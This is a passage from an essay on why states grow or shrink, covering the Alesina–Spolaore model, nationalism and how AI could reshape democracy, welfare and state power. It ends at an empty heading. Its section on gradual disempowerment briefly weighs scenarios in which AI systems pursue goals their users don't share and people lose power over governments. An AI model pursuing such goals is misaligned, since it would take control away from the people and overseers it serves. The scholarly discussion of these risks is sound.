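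Suppose there are *N* states of equal size. Each is 1/*N* wide, and a majority will vote to put the government in the middle. The people furthest away are then 1/(2*N*) from it, and the average distance is 1/(4*N*). Distance therefore costs the world *ga*/(4*N*) in total, and governments cost it *kN*. Adding states lowers the first of these costs and raises the second. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives the efficient number of states:

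*N* = ½√(*ga*/*k*)

If *ga* = 1 and *k* = 1/400, the efficient number is 10. Distance and government then each cost 1/40.

Alesina and Spolaore also asked how many states would last if people voted on borders. A proposal adds or removes one state and redraws the borders so that all states are equal in size again, and it passes only if a majority agrees in every state affected. The stable number is then √(*ga*/2*k*), or about 14 in the example. Matthias Dahm's thesis, *Coalitional Stability and Economic Efficiency* (2002), restates the exact result as the largest whole number below this value. That whole number exceeds the efficient number whenever *ga*/*k* is above 50.

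Voters want more states than is efficient because people who would end up further from their government can block the removal of a state, and they ignore the gains of people nearer the new capital. If a state were removed, the remaining states would become wider, so the government of the state at the end of the line would move inwards. Everyone in the outer half of that state would then be further from it by the full distance it had moved. They make up half the state's voters, which is enough to deny the removal a majority. The outcome therefore suits people at the edge of a state, whose distance from the government is 1/(2*N*), rather than people on average.

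### Paying regions to stay

Spolaore illustrates the same problem with three regions of equal population, called North, Centre and South. Suppose that a government costs each person $300 a year if every region has its own, and $100 if all three share one. In a union, the Centre's preferred policy is chosen because it lies between those of the other two. People in the North and South dislike this as much as losing $250 a year.

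They will vote to leave, since $250 is more than the $200 they save by staying. Each of them gains $50, but everyone in the Centre loses $200, so the three regions together are worse off. The Centre could prevent this by paying the others to stay. If each person in the Centre paid about $167 a year, each person in the North and South could receive $83, and everyone would be about $33 better off than under independence.

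Payments to persuade a region not to secede are rare. It is hard to measure how much a region minds being governed from elsewhere, and a region that minds a lot may also be rich, in which case poorer people would have to pay richer ones. The region also can't be sure that the payments will continue once it has given up the chance to leave. Italy made its promises to the German-speaking province of Bolzano believable through a 1971 agreement with Austria that let the International Court of Justice settle disputes.

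Governments usually move money from rich regions to poor ones, which can increase support for secession in the rich regions. Many Catalans who want independence complain about how much of their tax is spent elsewhere in Spain.

The conclusion that voting produces too many states is not very robust. Many constitutions require more than a simple majority to change borders. Dahm found that if two-thirds of voters in each state must agree, many arrangements can last. In the example, any number of equal states from 6 to 14 can last, including the efficient number, 10. The Independent Institute, an American think tank, published a review of Alesina and Spolaore's later book. According to the review, the result depends on the model's simplifying assumptions, and other assumptions can reverse it. There is some evidence for the result from local government, since economists who studied Japanese municipalities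 concluded that there were too many.

### Dictators, war and trade

The model's predictions change if rulers choose the borders. A ruler who keeps the taxes left over after paying for government earns more from one large state than from three small ones, because he pays the fixed cost only once. If he needs the support of only a few subjects, he can ignore the wishes of the rest. Alesina and Spolaore found that such rulers create states that are too large, and that democracy leads to secessions. The Ottoman sultans could tolerate a very mixed empire partly because they didn't need most of their subjects to agree with them.

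Danger from abroad also favours large states, because their people deal with fewer foreigners and pay less per head for defence. Alesina and Spolaore (1996), in *International Conflict, Defense Spending and the Size of Countries*, assumed that people sometimes have to divide resources with foreigners, and that this may lead to a conflict in which military strength decides who gets more. If *p* is the chance of such a conflict and *e* is the amount at stake for each person, the stable number of states becomes √((*ga* − *pe*)/2*k*). In the earlier example, raising *pe* from zero to a half reduces the number from 14 to 10.

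This is consistent with Tilly's account of how war enlarged European states, and with the break-up of the Soviet Union as the Cold War ended. Alesina and Spolaore also warned that peace between large states could lead to more small wars, because more borders mean more disputes.

Open trade makes it easier for small states to prosper. A country closed to trade can sell only to its own people, so a small one can't support large, specialised industries. With open trade, Singapore's six million people can import and export goods and services worth about three times their GDP. *Economic integration and political disintegration* (Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg, 2000) found that countries that trade less gain more economically from being large, and that the openness of international trade has influenced when states form and regions secede. Scottish nationalists adopted the slogan "Independence in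 Europe" in the late 1980s, when leaving the United Kingdom would not have meant leaving the European market.

Before 1914, trade grew while the number of countries fell. *Globalization and Political Structure* (Gancia, Ponzetto and Ventura, 2016) reports that there were 125 countries when the first wave of globalisation began and 54 by 1914. It also reports that trade collapsed between the world wars while the number of countries rose, reaching 76 by 1949. Trade and the number of countries grew together only after 1950.

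Their explanation is that borders obstruct trade and that governments have dealt with this in different ways. In the nineteenth century, governments often removed borders by unifying or conquering countries. Later they signed trade agreements and formed economic unions, which let small countries stay independent without losing access to markets. So trade makes small states viable only if governments keep borders open. The tariffs that the United States imposed in 2025 show that a small country can lose this access through another government's decision.

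### Nationalism and the shrinking of states

States grew in area for centuries, but towards the end of the nineteenth century they began to shrink on average, and they have continued to shrink since. Cederman, Girardin and Müller-Crepon (2023), in *Nationalism and the puzzle of reversing state size*, attribute the decline mainly to ethnic nationalism. They combined maps of state borders with maps of where ethnic groups lived, which in Europe go back to the nineteenth century, and looked at two ways a state can depart from the nationalist ideal.

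One study tested the hypotheses that states tend to shrink when they contain several ethnic groups and to grow when their dominant group also lives beyond their borders. It examined the state system as a whole, individual states and pairs of states. The analysis of pairs helped to distinguish secession from unification and from irredentism, meaning attempts to take land where a state's ethnic kin live.

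Cederman, Girardin and colleagues found that nationalism both enlarged and divided states, but that its dividing effect was stronger. In a chapter of their later book, *Nationalism and the Transformation of the State* (2025), they report that unification made states larger in the nineteenth century, as in Germany and Italy, but that secession outweighed it. Irredentism made no difference to average size, as one would expect, because moving land from one state to another leaves the average unchanged unless a state appears or disappears.

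A related study, *Shaping states into nations*, used European data since 1855 and found that two places divided by an ethnic boundary were more likely to be divided by a state border, or to become so later. A similar pattern appeared in Asia, but not in Africa or the Americas. Old ethnic maps are imperfect evidence, because nationalists drew some of them to support territorial claims, and people sometimes changed their identity to fit the state they lived in. These problems can't easily explain the link between ethnicity and secession, because the separate identity usually came before the border.

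These findings fit the Alesina–Spolaore model if nationalism raised *a*, which measures how much people mind being governed by others unlike them. A Czech peasant in 1750 may not have cared much that his emperor spoke German, but his great-grandson was more likely to mind. However, the model assumes that disagreement increases smoothly with distance, whereas nationalism makes it jump between one nation and the next. This jump could explain why Bavaria joined Prussia in a German state in 1871 while Czechs and Germans later separated.

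### Force, history and loyalty

In practice most regions can't vote to leave. Spain's constitutional court ruled Catalonia's 2017 independence referendum illegal, and police tried to stop it by force. Liechtenstein is unusual in giving each of its eleven municipalities a constitutional right to secede. Spolaore also extended his three-region example to the case where the North and South have to fight for independence. Each side buys weapons, and its chance of winning depends on how many it has compared with the other side. With the figures above, the union has a one in three chance of breaking up, whereas a vote would have ended it for certain. People who care more about leaving fight harder, so the same trade-off still affects the odds of secession.

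The model also leaves out history. It predicts that all states will be the same size, yet India has more than 1.4 billion people and Nauru about 12,000. In Africa, European governments drew borders with little regard for the people who lived there. *The Economic Approach to Political Borders* (Spolaore, 2022) describes research which found that ethnic groups split by these borders have suffered longer and more destructive violence. Most of the borders have survived, partly because African governments agreed in 1964 to respect them. The main exceptions are Eritrea and South Sudan.

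The model also assumes that people's preferences are fixed, but states can change them. Schools and military service helped make French peasants identify as French, which in the model lowers *a*. Borders can create loyalties as well. In the 1920s, Soviet officials drew the Central Asian republics roughly along ethnic lines. These areas had fewer revolts than north-eastern Kazakhstan, where the officials put European settlers under Kazakh titular rule. Seventy years later the republics became independent states. People can also accept large costs out of loyalty. West Germans have paid well over a trillion euros to support the former East Germany since 1990, and few have proposed separating again.

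### What AI could do to the two costs

The model was not designed with AI in mind, so applying it to AI is an inference. It is useful for identifying which effects of AI would matter. The table starts from the example above and changes one or both costs.

| Change | Efficient number of states | Stable number under voting |
|---|---|---|
| None (*ga* = 1, *k* = 1/400) | 10 | 14 |
| *k* falls to a quarter | 20 | 28 |
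| *k* rises fourfold | 5 | 7 |
| *a* falls to a quarter | 5 | 7 |
| Both *k* and *a* fall to a quarter | 10 | 14 |

AI could lower *k*, the fixed cost of running a state, by making administration cheaper. Tuvalu has about 10,000 people and still needs laws, accounts, a tax system and diplomats. Software that drafted legislation or checked the terms of a treaty would help Tuvalu more per person than India. But rich governments spend most of their money on things whose cost grows with population, such as pensions, teaching and health care. AI that halved the cost of teaching each child would save every country about the same amount per child, so it would hardly change the best size for a state.

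AI could also raise *k*. Training a leading model costs the same whether five million or five hundred million people use it, and so does designing a defence against AI-guided weapons or cyberattacks. A small state might avoid these costs by buying AI from abroad, just as most small states buy their fighter aircraft. It would then depend on foreign governments and companies continuing to sell, just as a small state can depend on open borders for trade.

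AI's effect on *a* is also hard to predict. Cheap translation could let Hungarian speakers in Romania deal with every office in their own language, and AI tutors could teach in languages with too few speakers to support a school system. Some decisions that a whole country now has to share would become individual choices, giving minorities less reason to secede. The country would still have to decide collectively on matters such as whether to go to war or which court has the final say. And if minorities no longer needed to learn the majority's language, they might remain more distinct, which could raise *a* over a few generations.

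Wealth could matter too, although the simple model leaves it out because it assumes an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone. Spolaore (2022) thinks most people are willing to trade some income for more autonomy, and people who are much richer can afford to give up more. If AI made ordinary people rich, more of them might accept the extra cost of a small state. If AI let rulers manage without popular support, the model's results for dictators would be the better guide, and states might grow.

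So we cannot tell from the model whether AI would lead to more states or fewer. Nobody can yet reliably estimate its effects on *k* and *a*, and because of the square root, even a large change in either would have a proportionally smaller effect on the number of states. The model also uses a single *k*, although states can share some functions and keep others. Estonia relies on NATO for much of its defence and on the European Union for its trade policy, but runs its own schools and courts. If AI made defence and computing more expensive but everything else cheaper to run, the most likely result would be more and smaller states, grouped in larger alliances and with less control over their own security.

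## What would become of nations if AI did most of the work

Alesina and Spolaore's model assumes that people mind who governs them, and that democratic governments have to do what most voters want. Both assumptions could fail if AI did most of the work. If Gellner was right about why nations exist, people might stop needing them. Governments might also stop sharing power, if they share it because they need their people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.

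### Work, language and national feeling

Gellner died in 1995 and did not write about machines that could do office work, so applying his theory to AI is an inference. He thought people became attached to nations because their incomes depended on the standard culture taught in a state's schools. If AI did nearly all the work, few incomes would depend on that culture. Speaking the majority's language badly would do a young person little harm if there were no jobs to apply for and software could translate everything else. National feeling would then fade over a few generations.

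This argument holds only if Gellner was right about where nations came from. Wimmer and Feinstein found no evidence that industrialisation helped to create nation-states. If it didn't, nation-states could survive the end of industrial work.

The argument also depends on translation weakening national feeling, and there is little evidence that it does. When eBay began translating listings for buyers in Latin America, American exports there through the site rose by about 11%, according to a study by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues. In 2025 Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes found that in parts of the United States where more people used Google Translate, translators' employment grew more slowly and employers asked less often for foreign language skills. So people trade more across languages and have less reason to learn them. Neither study measured national feeling,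 and people who never learn a second language may know other countries less well.

People who understand each other perfectly can still want separate states. Fewer than one in five people in Ireland spoke Irish in 1911, and most of the nationalists who won independence a decade later had grown up speaking English. Serbs and Croats could understand each other's speech when they went to war in 1991. Translation would also not help people whom the majority refuses to accept for reasons other than language.

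Surveys do not show a general decline in national attachment. In the European Commission's Eurobarometer surveys, about nine in ten EU citizens say they feel attached to their own country, and about six in ten to the EU. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey of more than twenty countries, a median of 91% said that speaking the national language was important for truly belonging to the nation.

National pride has fallen in some rich countries. The polling company Gallup found that 58% of Americans were extremely or very proud of their nationality in 2025, down from about 90% in the early 2000s. But the share among Democrats fell from 62% to 36% in the year Donald Trump returned to office, which looks like a reaction to politics, not technology. People can also be ashamed of their country because they feel they belong to it. None of these surveys tests the argument directly, since AI has not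 yet replaced most work anywhere.

Some governments are trying to make sure that AI works in their own languages. In 2023 Iceland, which has about 400,000 people, worked with OpenAI to improve GPT-4's Icelandic. In 2025 Swiss public universities released Apertus, a language model trained on text in more than a thousand languages, including Romansh. South Korea chose five domestic teams that year to compete to build a national model. Industrial policy and security explain much of the investment in these projects, but Gellner's view that a modern state depends on controlling education suggests another motive. If children learn from AI tutors, a state that wants them to grow up as members of the nation will need some control over the tutors.

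AI could weaken a national culture even if its language survived. Anderson thought that newspaper readers came to imagine a nation because thousands of strangers were reading the same page, and software that wrote each person's news to order would end that shared reading. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) compares the possible outcome to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have better tools and wider audiences for their art than ever but whose cultures are marginal within modern states. Human culture might also flourish while machines made and selected most of what people read and watched. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to the paper, argues that machines may supply the culture, but people will decide what succeeds as long as they still have most of the money.

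### Income that depends on citizenship

Even if Gellner was right about how nations began, something else could sustain them later, as happened in Estonia under Soviet rule. One possibility is government income, which many people without jobs would depend on. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays on what AGI would do to the incentives of states and companies, point out that governments would find it hard to pay a basic income to non-citizens. Governments would also lose their main economic reason for admitting immigrants. Drago and Laine expect something like "a global caste system based on country of birth". Citizenship would then be a person's most valuable asset, as culture was in Gellner's account of industrial society.

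The rich Gulf states already partly resemble a nation where AI does most of the work. Foreigners make up nearly nine in ten residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and do most of the work, while citizens receive benefits such as subsidised housing and well-paid government jobs. Very few foreigners can become citizens, and since 2024 Kuwait's government has stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship.

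A valuable resource can strengthen the demand for a new state. In the early 1970s the Scottish National Party campaigned on the slogan "It's Scotland's oil", and went from one seat in the British parliament in 1970 to eleven in October 1974. If a few regions earned most of the money from AI, their people might also ask why they should share it. But sharing a payment doesn't make people a nation. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and few of them want independence.

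Automation might also make politics matter more to people. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, told the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in January 2026 that people living on a basic income might in effect become full-time activists, because they could advance only by persuading the government to pay them more. Many of these campaigns could be ethnic, since ethnic groups often already have leaders, media and grievances. On this view, automation would strengthen nationalism.

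### Why governments shared power

That activism would be useless if the government had no reason to listen, and Garfinkel (2021) argued in *Is democracy a fad?* that it might not have one. States have existed for five thousand years, but democracy became common only in the last two hundred. Trends of that length have often reversed, as the spread of democracy in ancient Greece did.

Garfinkel explained the recent rise of democracy with a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In their theory, elites resist democracy because poorer voters may take their wealth, and they give way when they fear the voters less or a revolt more. Industrialisation made elites fear voters less, because a government can divide a great estate among the peasants who farm it but can't easily divide a car factory, and the factory's owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Factory owners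 also gained from some of the policies that voters wanted, such as schools. Industrialisation made revolt a greater threat, because workers lived close together in cities, could stop production by striking, and served in mass armies.

Full automation would reverse most of this. Strikes and refusals to serve would achieve nothing, and machines might suppress protests. Schools and welfare would no longer make the owners richer, while a large class without work would have strong reasons to demand redistribution. Garfinkel thought there was roughly a four-in-five chance that, if people and states still exist in a thousand years, a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies than now. This figure depends a good deal on which trends one compares democracy with, and he himself noted that Christianity and Islam have been spreading for many centuries without a reversal.

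Kulveit and colleagues describe the same dependence from the government's side. Governments need people's taxes, so they have reason to keep people educated and productive. They need soldiers and police, who may refuse orders. In August 1991, for example, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Gorbachev collapsed. Governments also need officials and judges, who interpret the law as they apply it. Kulveit and colleagues think that these pressures may do more than elections to keep governments serving their people. Duvenaud's summary for 80,000 Hours was that "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." AI would remove these pressures, even if no government intended it, since each could automate its army or its offices because its rivals were doing so.

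The historical claim is partly right. Boix, a political scientist at Princeton, writes that industrialisation helped create mass politics and arguably modern representative democracy. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men in 1918, after a war it had fought with conscripts, and the United States lowered its voting age to 18 during the Vietnam War. But New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them as soldiers, and Switzerland denied women the vote in national elections until 1971, although they had worked there all along. Being needed doesn't guarantee good treatment either. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* raises the possibility that governments already serve people less well than Kulveit and colleagues assume, in which case the means of correcting them may be weaker too.

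Voting can protect people whose labour nobody needs. Most pensioners neither work nor fight, and they pay less tax than they did, yet governments in the OECD spend about 8% of GDP on public pensions, partly because older people vote in large numbers. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and who therefore have their own reason to support pensions. Pensioners' votes also count only because soldiers, judges and officials accept the results of elections. If machines did those jobs, the people who controlled the machines could choose whether to accept the results.

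### What oil did to governments

Some governments already depend much less than others on their people's work. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from sources such as oil instead of taxes on its people. The theory is that such a government has less need to consult its people, and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Drago and Laine call the AI version of this problem the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" that economists blame for poor government and slow growth in many oil and mining countries.

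In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross tested the theory on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He compared how much each state relied on oil exports with how democratic it was five years later, allowing for its income, religion and earlier level of democracy. A state as reliant on oil exports as Nigeria or Kuwait lost about 1.5 points on a ten-point scale of democracy. That is a substantial loss, but much smaller than the gap between Norway and Saudi Arabia, most of which must have other causes.

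Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the result in 2011, objecting that oil countries may differ from others in ways unrelated to oil, such as having had weak governments before anyone found it. So they followed countries over time, in some cases from 1800, and found that countries did not generally become less democratic as their resource income rose. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that the harm began only in the 1970s, when governments took over the oil fields from foreign companies and kept far more of the money. If Ross and Andersen are right, the effect depends on whether the government receives the income, not just on whether the country has a valuable resource.

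Oil can help democracy, according to Thad Dunning's *Crude Democracy* (2008). Where the rich own farms and factories and the state owns the oil, voters can pay for welfare out of oil revenue instead of taxing the rich, who then have less reason to support a coup. One of his examples was Venezuela, which stayed democratic from 1958 to the end of the century while much of South America fell under military rule. But AI might have the opposite effect. The rich would own the AI companies, so voters who wanted welfare would have to tax the rich.

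Governments with similar resources have also spent the money very differently. Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocrat in power throughout. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers pay for welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's did.

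Drago and Laine don't find this reassuring, because a ruler can withdraw the welfare once the threat has passed, and AI surveillance and armed drones might prevent the threat from arising. They put more trust in democratic institutions that exist before the money arrives. One study they cite found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway, the best-known example, had been a stable democracy with competent, honest officials for decades before it found oil in the North Sea, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. They contrast it with the Democratic Republic of Congo, where about three-quarters of people live on less than $2.15 a day despite vast mineral wealth. One reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected online that the two countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison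 to show what good institutions achieved.

Norway is encouraging for countries that are already democracies, but it isn't a test of full automation. Only about 30% of its government's revenue comes from oil, most Norwegians work and pay income tax, and the army conscripts young men and women. Even Saudi Arabia, where oil provides about 75% of government revenue, needs millions of foreign workers and an army of human soldiers. No government has ever done without people, so studies of oil states can show only what happens when a government needs them somewhat less.

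### How far AI resembles oil

AI might make governments even less dependent on their people than oil has. People have to drill and ship oil, and it eventually runs out, which gives Gulf rulers a reason to educate their citizens for other work. Drago and Laine argue that AI would do the work itself and would not run out, so rulers would no longer have that reason to educate their citizens.

A government that owns an oil field can sell the oil and keep the money, but most governments will not own a leading AI company. In the average OECD country, corporate taxes would have to rise more than fivefold to replace the taxes on personal income and payrolls. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), a model of an automated British economy, suggests that the ordinary corporate tax would collect almost nothing. British firms would pay large, tax-deductible licence fees to the companies that own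 the AI, and competition would remove most of the remaining profit. A tax on robots would be easy to collect but would also miss the licence fees. To reach them, Britain would need a levy on AI revenue or a tax on payments leaving the country.

The comparison with oil states fits the few countries where the leading AI companies are based, mainly the United States and China, better than the rest. A country without such a company could lose the taxes its workers pay and gain nothing to replace them. Its government, like that of an oil state, would have little reason to invest in its people, but it would have no similar income with which to buy their support.

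Governments that expect AI to do most of the work could act while they still depend on voters. *Position* (2026) argues that they should tax tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, before they lose the incentive to do so. It supports this by claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Oman's record on child deaths suggests otherwise, but the argument about timing doesn't depend on this example.

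Other replies accept the danger but expect a different outcome. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the most convincing scenarios end with a small number of people holding power, unless the AI systems themselves pursue goals that their users don't share. People would still own the machines and receive the income from them. The leaders of the United States, China and a few companies could ask honest AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and there would be few enough of them to reach an agreement. The paper roughly estimates that scenarios in which everyone loses power even though AI does what its users want are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. Ordinary citizens might see little difference between a few people holding power and nobody holding it, but the difference matters a great deal for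 the state, because people would still govern it in the first case.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual accounts for assuming that technical progress will continue without interruption. If progress stalled for decades when AI could do half of today's jobs, governments would still need the other half of the workforce and would have had time to adapt. By contrast, in a simulation in Sahoo's *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (2026), people's ability to govern declines past recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with safeguards. The model is not fitted to data from any real government, so these timescales are weak evidence.

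### Democracy, welfare and the claim to act for a nation

Drago and Laine, like Garfinkel, argue mostly about democracy and welfare, which are distinct from the nation-state. Three oil states show how a country can have some of these features without the others.

| State | Do elections decide who governs? | Broad public welfare? | On what ground do the rulers claim to rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Yes | Yes | The people, under a constitutional monarchy |
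| Oman | No | Yes | Mainly dynasty and Islam |
| Equatorial Guinea | No, although it holds them | Very little | The people |

Democracy looks the most vulnerable of the three. It limits what rulers can do, and if they didn't need their people's work, they would have less to fear from ending it. Existing democracies have habits, courts and constitutions that Equatorial Guinea never had, which should slow any move to end democracy and might stop it.

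Welfare could outlast democracy because it would become cheap. Oman already provides welfare without being a democracy. If AI made a country ten times richer, its government could give everyone today's average income for about a tenth of GDP. But without democracy, people would receive this income as a favour, and could do little to keep it if a later ruler decided to stop it.

Rule in the nation's name is the part of the nation-state least likely to disappear if AI does most of the work, because a dictator can easily claim to rule that way. Teodoro Obiang, who has ruled Equatorial Guinea since 1979, still holds elections, and the official result in 2022 gave him about 95% of the vote. A ruler who needs no workers or taxpayers may still need to claim that he rules for the nation, because foreign governments expect it and a rival could otherwise make the claim against him.

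Oil seems to have helped some rulers to rule without building a nation. Several absolute monarchies that Wimmer and Feinstein did not yet count as nation-states in 2001 were rich in oil, and their rulers had never had to offer their subjects a share in the state in return for taxes or military service. Yet these monarchies have since moved towards nationalism. The United Arab Emirates introduced compulsory military service for young men in 2014, partly to strengthen national identity, although it could afford to hire soldiers from abroad. In 2022 Saudi Arabia created a national holiday, Founding Day, which traces the state to 1727, before the ruling family allied with the preacher whose doctrine long justified their power.

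## Whether AI strengthens or weakens a state's control of its territory

A government can claim to act for a nation without controlling the whole country, but to be a state in Weber's sense it must keep a monopoly of force throughout its territory. How well it does so depends on state capacity, its ability to carry out its decisions. AI could increase that capacity by giving governments better information and more obedient staff. It could also give rebels and foreign enemies cheap ways to attack places that governments used to be able to protect.

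### The narrow corridor

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that people are free only where the state and society are about equally strong. They call a state too weak to keep order or protect rights an "absent Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's book of 1651, and a state that society is too weak to restrain a "despotic Leviathan". The corridor between the two is narrow because officials and citizens both keep trying to gain power, and a country stays inside it only while neither side gets far ahead.

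Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, argue that AGI could push a free country out of the corridor on either side. Its government could use AI to watch and control people, or private groups could gain AI's abilities faster than the government and escape its authority. Technology has upset the balance between state and society before, when factory work gave workers more power and democratic governments adapted by introducing social insurance and formal collective bargaining. Nobody has a good way to measure how close a country is to either edge, so the framework helps sort the possible effects of AGI but can't show which are more likely.

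Bullock and colleagues expect AGI to affect individual officials' decisions, the structure of government agencies, and how citizens tell governments what they want.

Officials often use their discretion to ignore minor offences. A traffic officer may overlook a driver who rolls slowly past a stop sign at an empty junction, but in 2022 Tesla had to recall driving software that let cars do this. If AI checked every camera feed, governments could punish every small breach of laws that legislators never expected to be enforced so strictly. But AI could make better decisions than current government software. The US tax service's automated audits have fallen heavily on poor claimants, especially Black single mothers, partly because their returns are simple enough for software that follows fixed rules. A more capable system could consider people's circumstances and also examine the complicated returns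 of the rich. Its mistakes would be harder to deal with than an official's, because nobody can punish an AI and many agencies might rely on the same model.

AI agents could take over the posts in a government agency, or a single system could replace the posts and make all the decisions. Bullock and colleagues worry most about control becoming centralised. A minister who wants to misuse an agency today needs many people to cooperate, but with a single system he might need only the few who run it.

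Citizens could gain influence through digital twins, which are AI models of individual people's political preferences. A twin could answer government consultations or vote on its owner's behalf, far more often than the owner has time to. So far, language models have simulated election results consistently only for simple ballots. Twins could also misrepresent their owners or be manipulated, and people who left politics to them might lose the habit of taking part. This is a problem for the balance between state and society, because the changes to officials and agencies mostly strengthen the government, and digital twins, which are meant to strengthen citizens, are the least developed change.

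### Better information and more obedient staff

Watching a population used to take a lot of people. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees, one for every 180 inhabitants, and a larger number of informers. Much of what they collected sat unread in files. AI could read such material as it arrived, at a small fraction of the cost.

Rulers also have to watch their own officials. In *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays for the Foundation for American Innovation, Samuel Hammond, who co-wrote the corridor paper, cites a study of the United States between 1817 and 1905 by Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso. Railways and telegraph lines reached different places at different times, so the two economists could compare places where politicians in Washington could easily check on their agents with places where they couldn't. They found that the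 federal bureaucracy grew as checking became easier. Before that, politicians had relied on small networks of people they trusted personally.

AI could make checking cheaper still, and it could replace some of the agents. Feldstein, in *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression*, lists cheaper surveillance and help with disloyal agents among the advantages AI offers autocrats. But information is useful only if somebody acts on it. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department that tested an AI model for finding fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms the model identified did not exist, but the department had no clear procedure for dealing with them and often acted late or inconsistently.

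### Digital government so far

Estonia has one of the most successful digital governments, most of which it built before modern AI. Since 2001 its agencies have exchanged records through a shared system, so people rarely have to give the state the same information twice. After parents register a birth, the state offers them child benefit without an application. Just over half of the votes in the 2023 parliamentary election were cast online. For many of their records, citizens can see which officials have looked at them, which gives citizens some power to watch the state. Estonia's employment service has used AI since 2020 to predict which jobseekers risk long-term unemployment, but a person still decides how to help them.

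In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI assistant on the government's website, as a minister who would make public contracts free of corruption. Rama was legally responsible for it. Three months later, a court put the director of the agency that had developed Diella under house arrest on suspicion of rigging contracts. There is little public evidence that Diella has made contracting cleaner, and the case shows that an AI minister cannot be trusted more than the people who run it.

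The United Arab Emirates has more money and fewer political obstacles. In 2025 it announced that AI would help to draft and review laws, and expected this to make legislation up to 70% faster. Abu Dhabi, its largest emirate, plans to spend about $3.5 billion on running its government with AI by 2027, and residents can already use one app for hundreds of services. The 70% figure is a target, and faster drafting matters less in a country whose rulers don't have to persuade an elected parliament.

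Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how automation can let a government do harm on a much larger scale. Between 2015 and 2019 it used a simple calculation, not AI, to look for people who had been overpaid welfare. The system took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in half a year, then lost his job and truthfully reported no income, would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. He then had to prove that he did not owe the money.

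Staff had previously checked about 20,000 such cases a year. At its height, the automated system sent about that many letters a week. The government wrongly claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people, and some families blamed the scheme for suicides. A Royal Commission found in 2023 that officials had received advice as early as 2014 that the method was probably unlawful. A more capable AI might have noticed the error, but it would still have sent the letters if it simply followed instructions.

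### Repression and resistance

Some governments use the same capacity to suppress opposition. Feldstein and Joshi (2026) report in *The Disruptive Politics of AI* that the average score on an index of digital repression rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. The index covers surveillance, censorship, internet shutdowns and disinformation. Repression increased in countries where it was already severe, such as China, Russia and Myanmar, but also in the United States, Argentina and Italy.

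Feldstein and Joshi think AI is a major cause. It lets security services search messages, bank records, location data and drone footage much faster than people could, and falling costs have made it affordable for governments with less capacity. In 2021 a small number of repressive states were the main users. The timing fits, but is weak evidence of how much AI contributed, because a government can shut down the internet or block a website without AI.

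Technology has also helped opponents of governments. Feldstein and Joshi point to Hungary, where new channels outside the state-controlled media helped voters remove a powerful incumbent, and to Nepal and Bangladesh, where young protesters used smartphones and social media to drive their leaders from office. But the protesters in Bangladesh succeeded only after army commanders decided, in August 2024, that their troops would not fire on crowds to enforce a curfew. Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled the next day. As in Moscow in 1991, the outcome depended on soldiers who could refuse an order, which armed machines might not do.

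### Governments that adapt slowly

Hammond expects AI to weaken liberal governments because companies and individuals adopt technology faster than government agencies do, and because constitutions limit governments more strictly than private organisations. If AI could detect lies almost perfectly, for example, an American court still couldn't force a defendant to take a test, but an employer might analyse a recording of a worker's face without telling him. Hammond accepts, however, that cheaper monitoring has made states grow.

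The third part of the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* describes a scenario in which the United States government hardly changes. AI tax advisers make their clients' affairs too complicated to audit, AI-written lawsuits overwhelm the courts, and regulators can check only a small part of what companies do. People turn to private arbitration, private schools and private security. In this scenario, the country is a failed state by 2040, except for a scattering of well-run towns. The rest of the world consists of police states and Gulf-style monarchies, failed states, and open societies with digital governments like Estonia's. Strong states conquer their failed neighbours.

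Hammond supports the scenario with the example of taxis. He says that in markets like New York City, traditional taxis' share of trips fell from about 90% to 10% in five years, which moved control from a public commission to companies such as Uber. But the commission still licenses Uber's drivers and vehicles, and in 2018 the city capped the number of vehicles and set minimum pay. The companies had replaced the old taxi business before the government could respond with these rules.

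His scenario therefore depends on the government failing to respond for about fifteen years. That is possible in some areas, because American agencies often use very old software and Congress is slow to agree on reforms. But AI could also help the government catch up, and losing tax revenue would give it a strong incentive to use AI for this.

### Drones and distance

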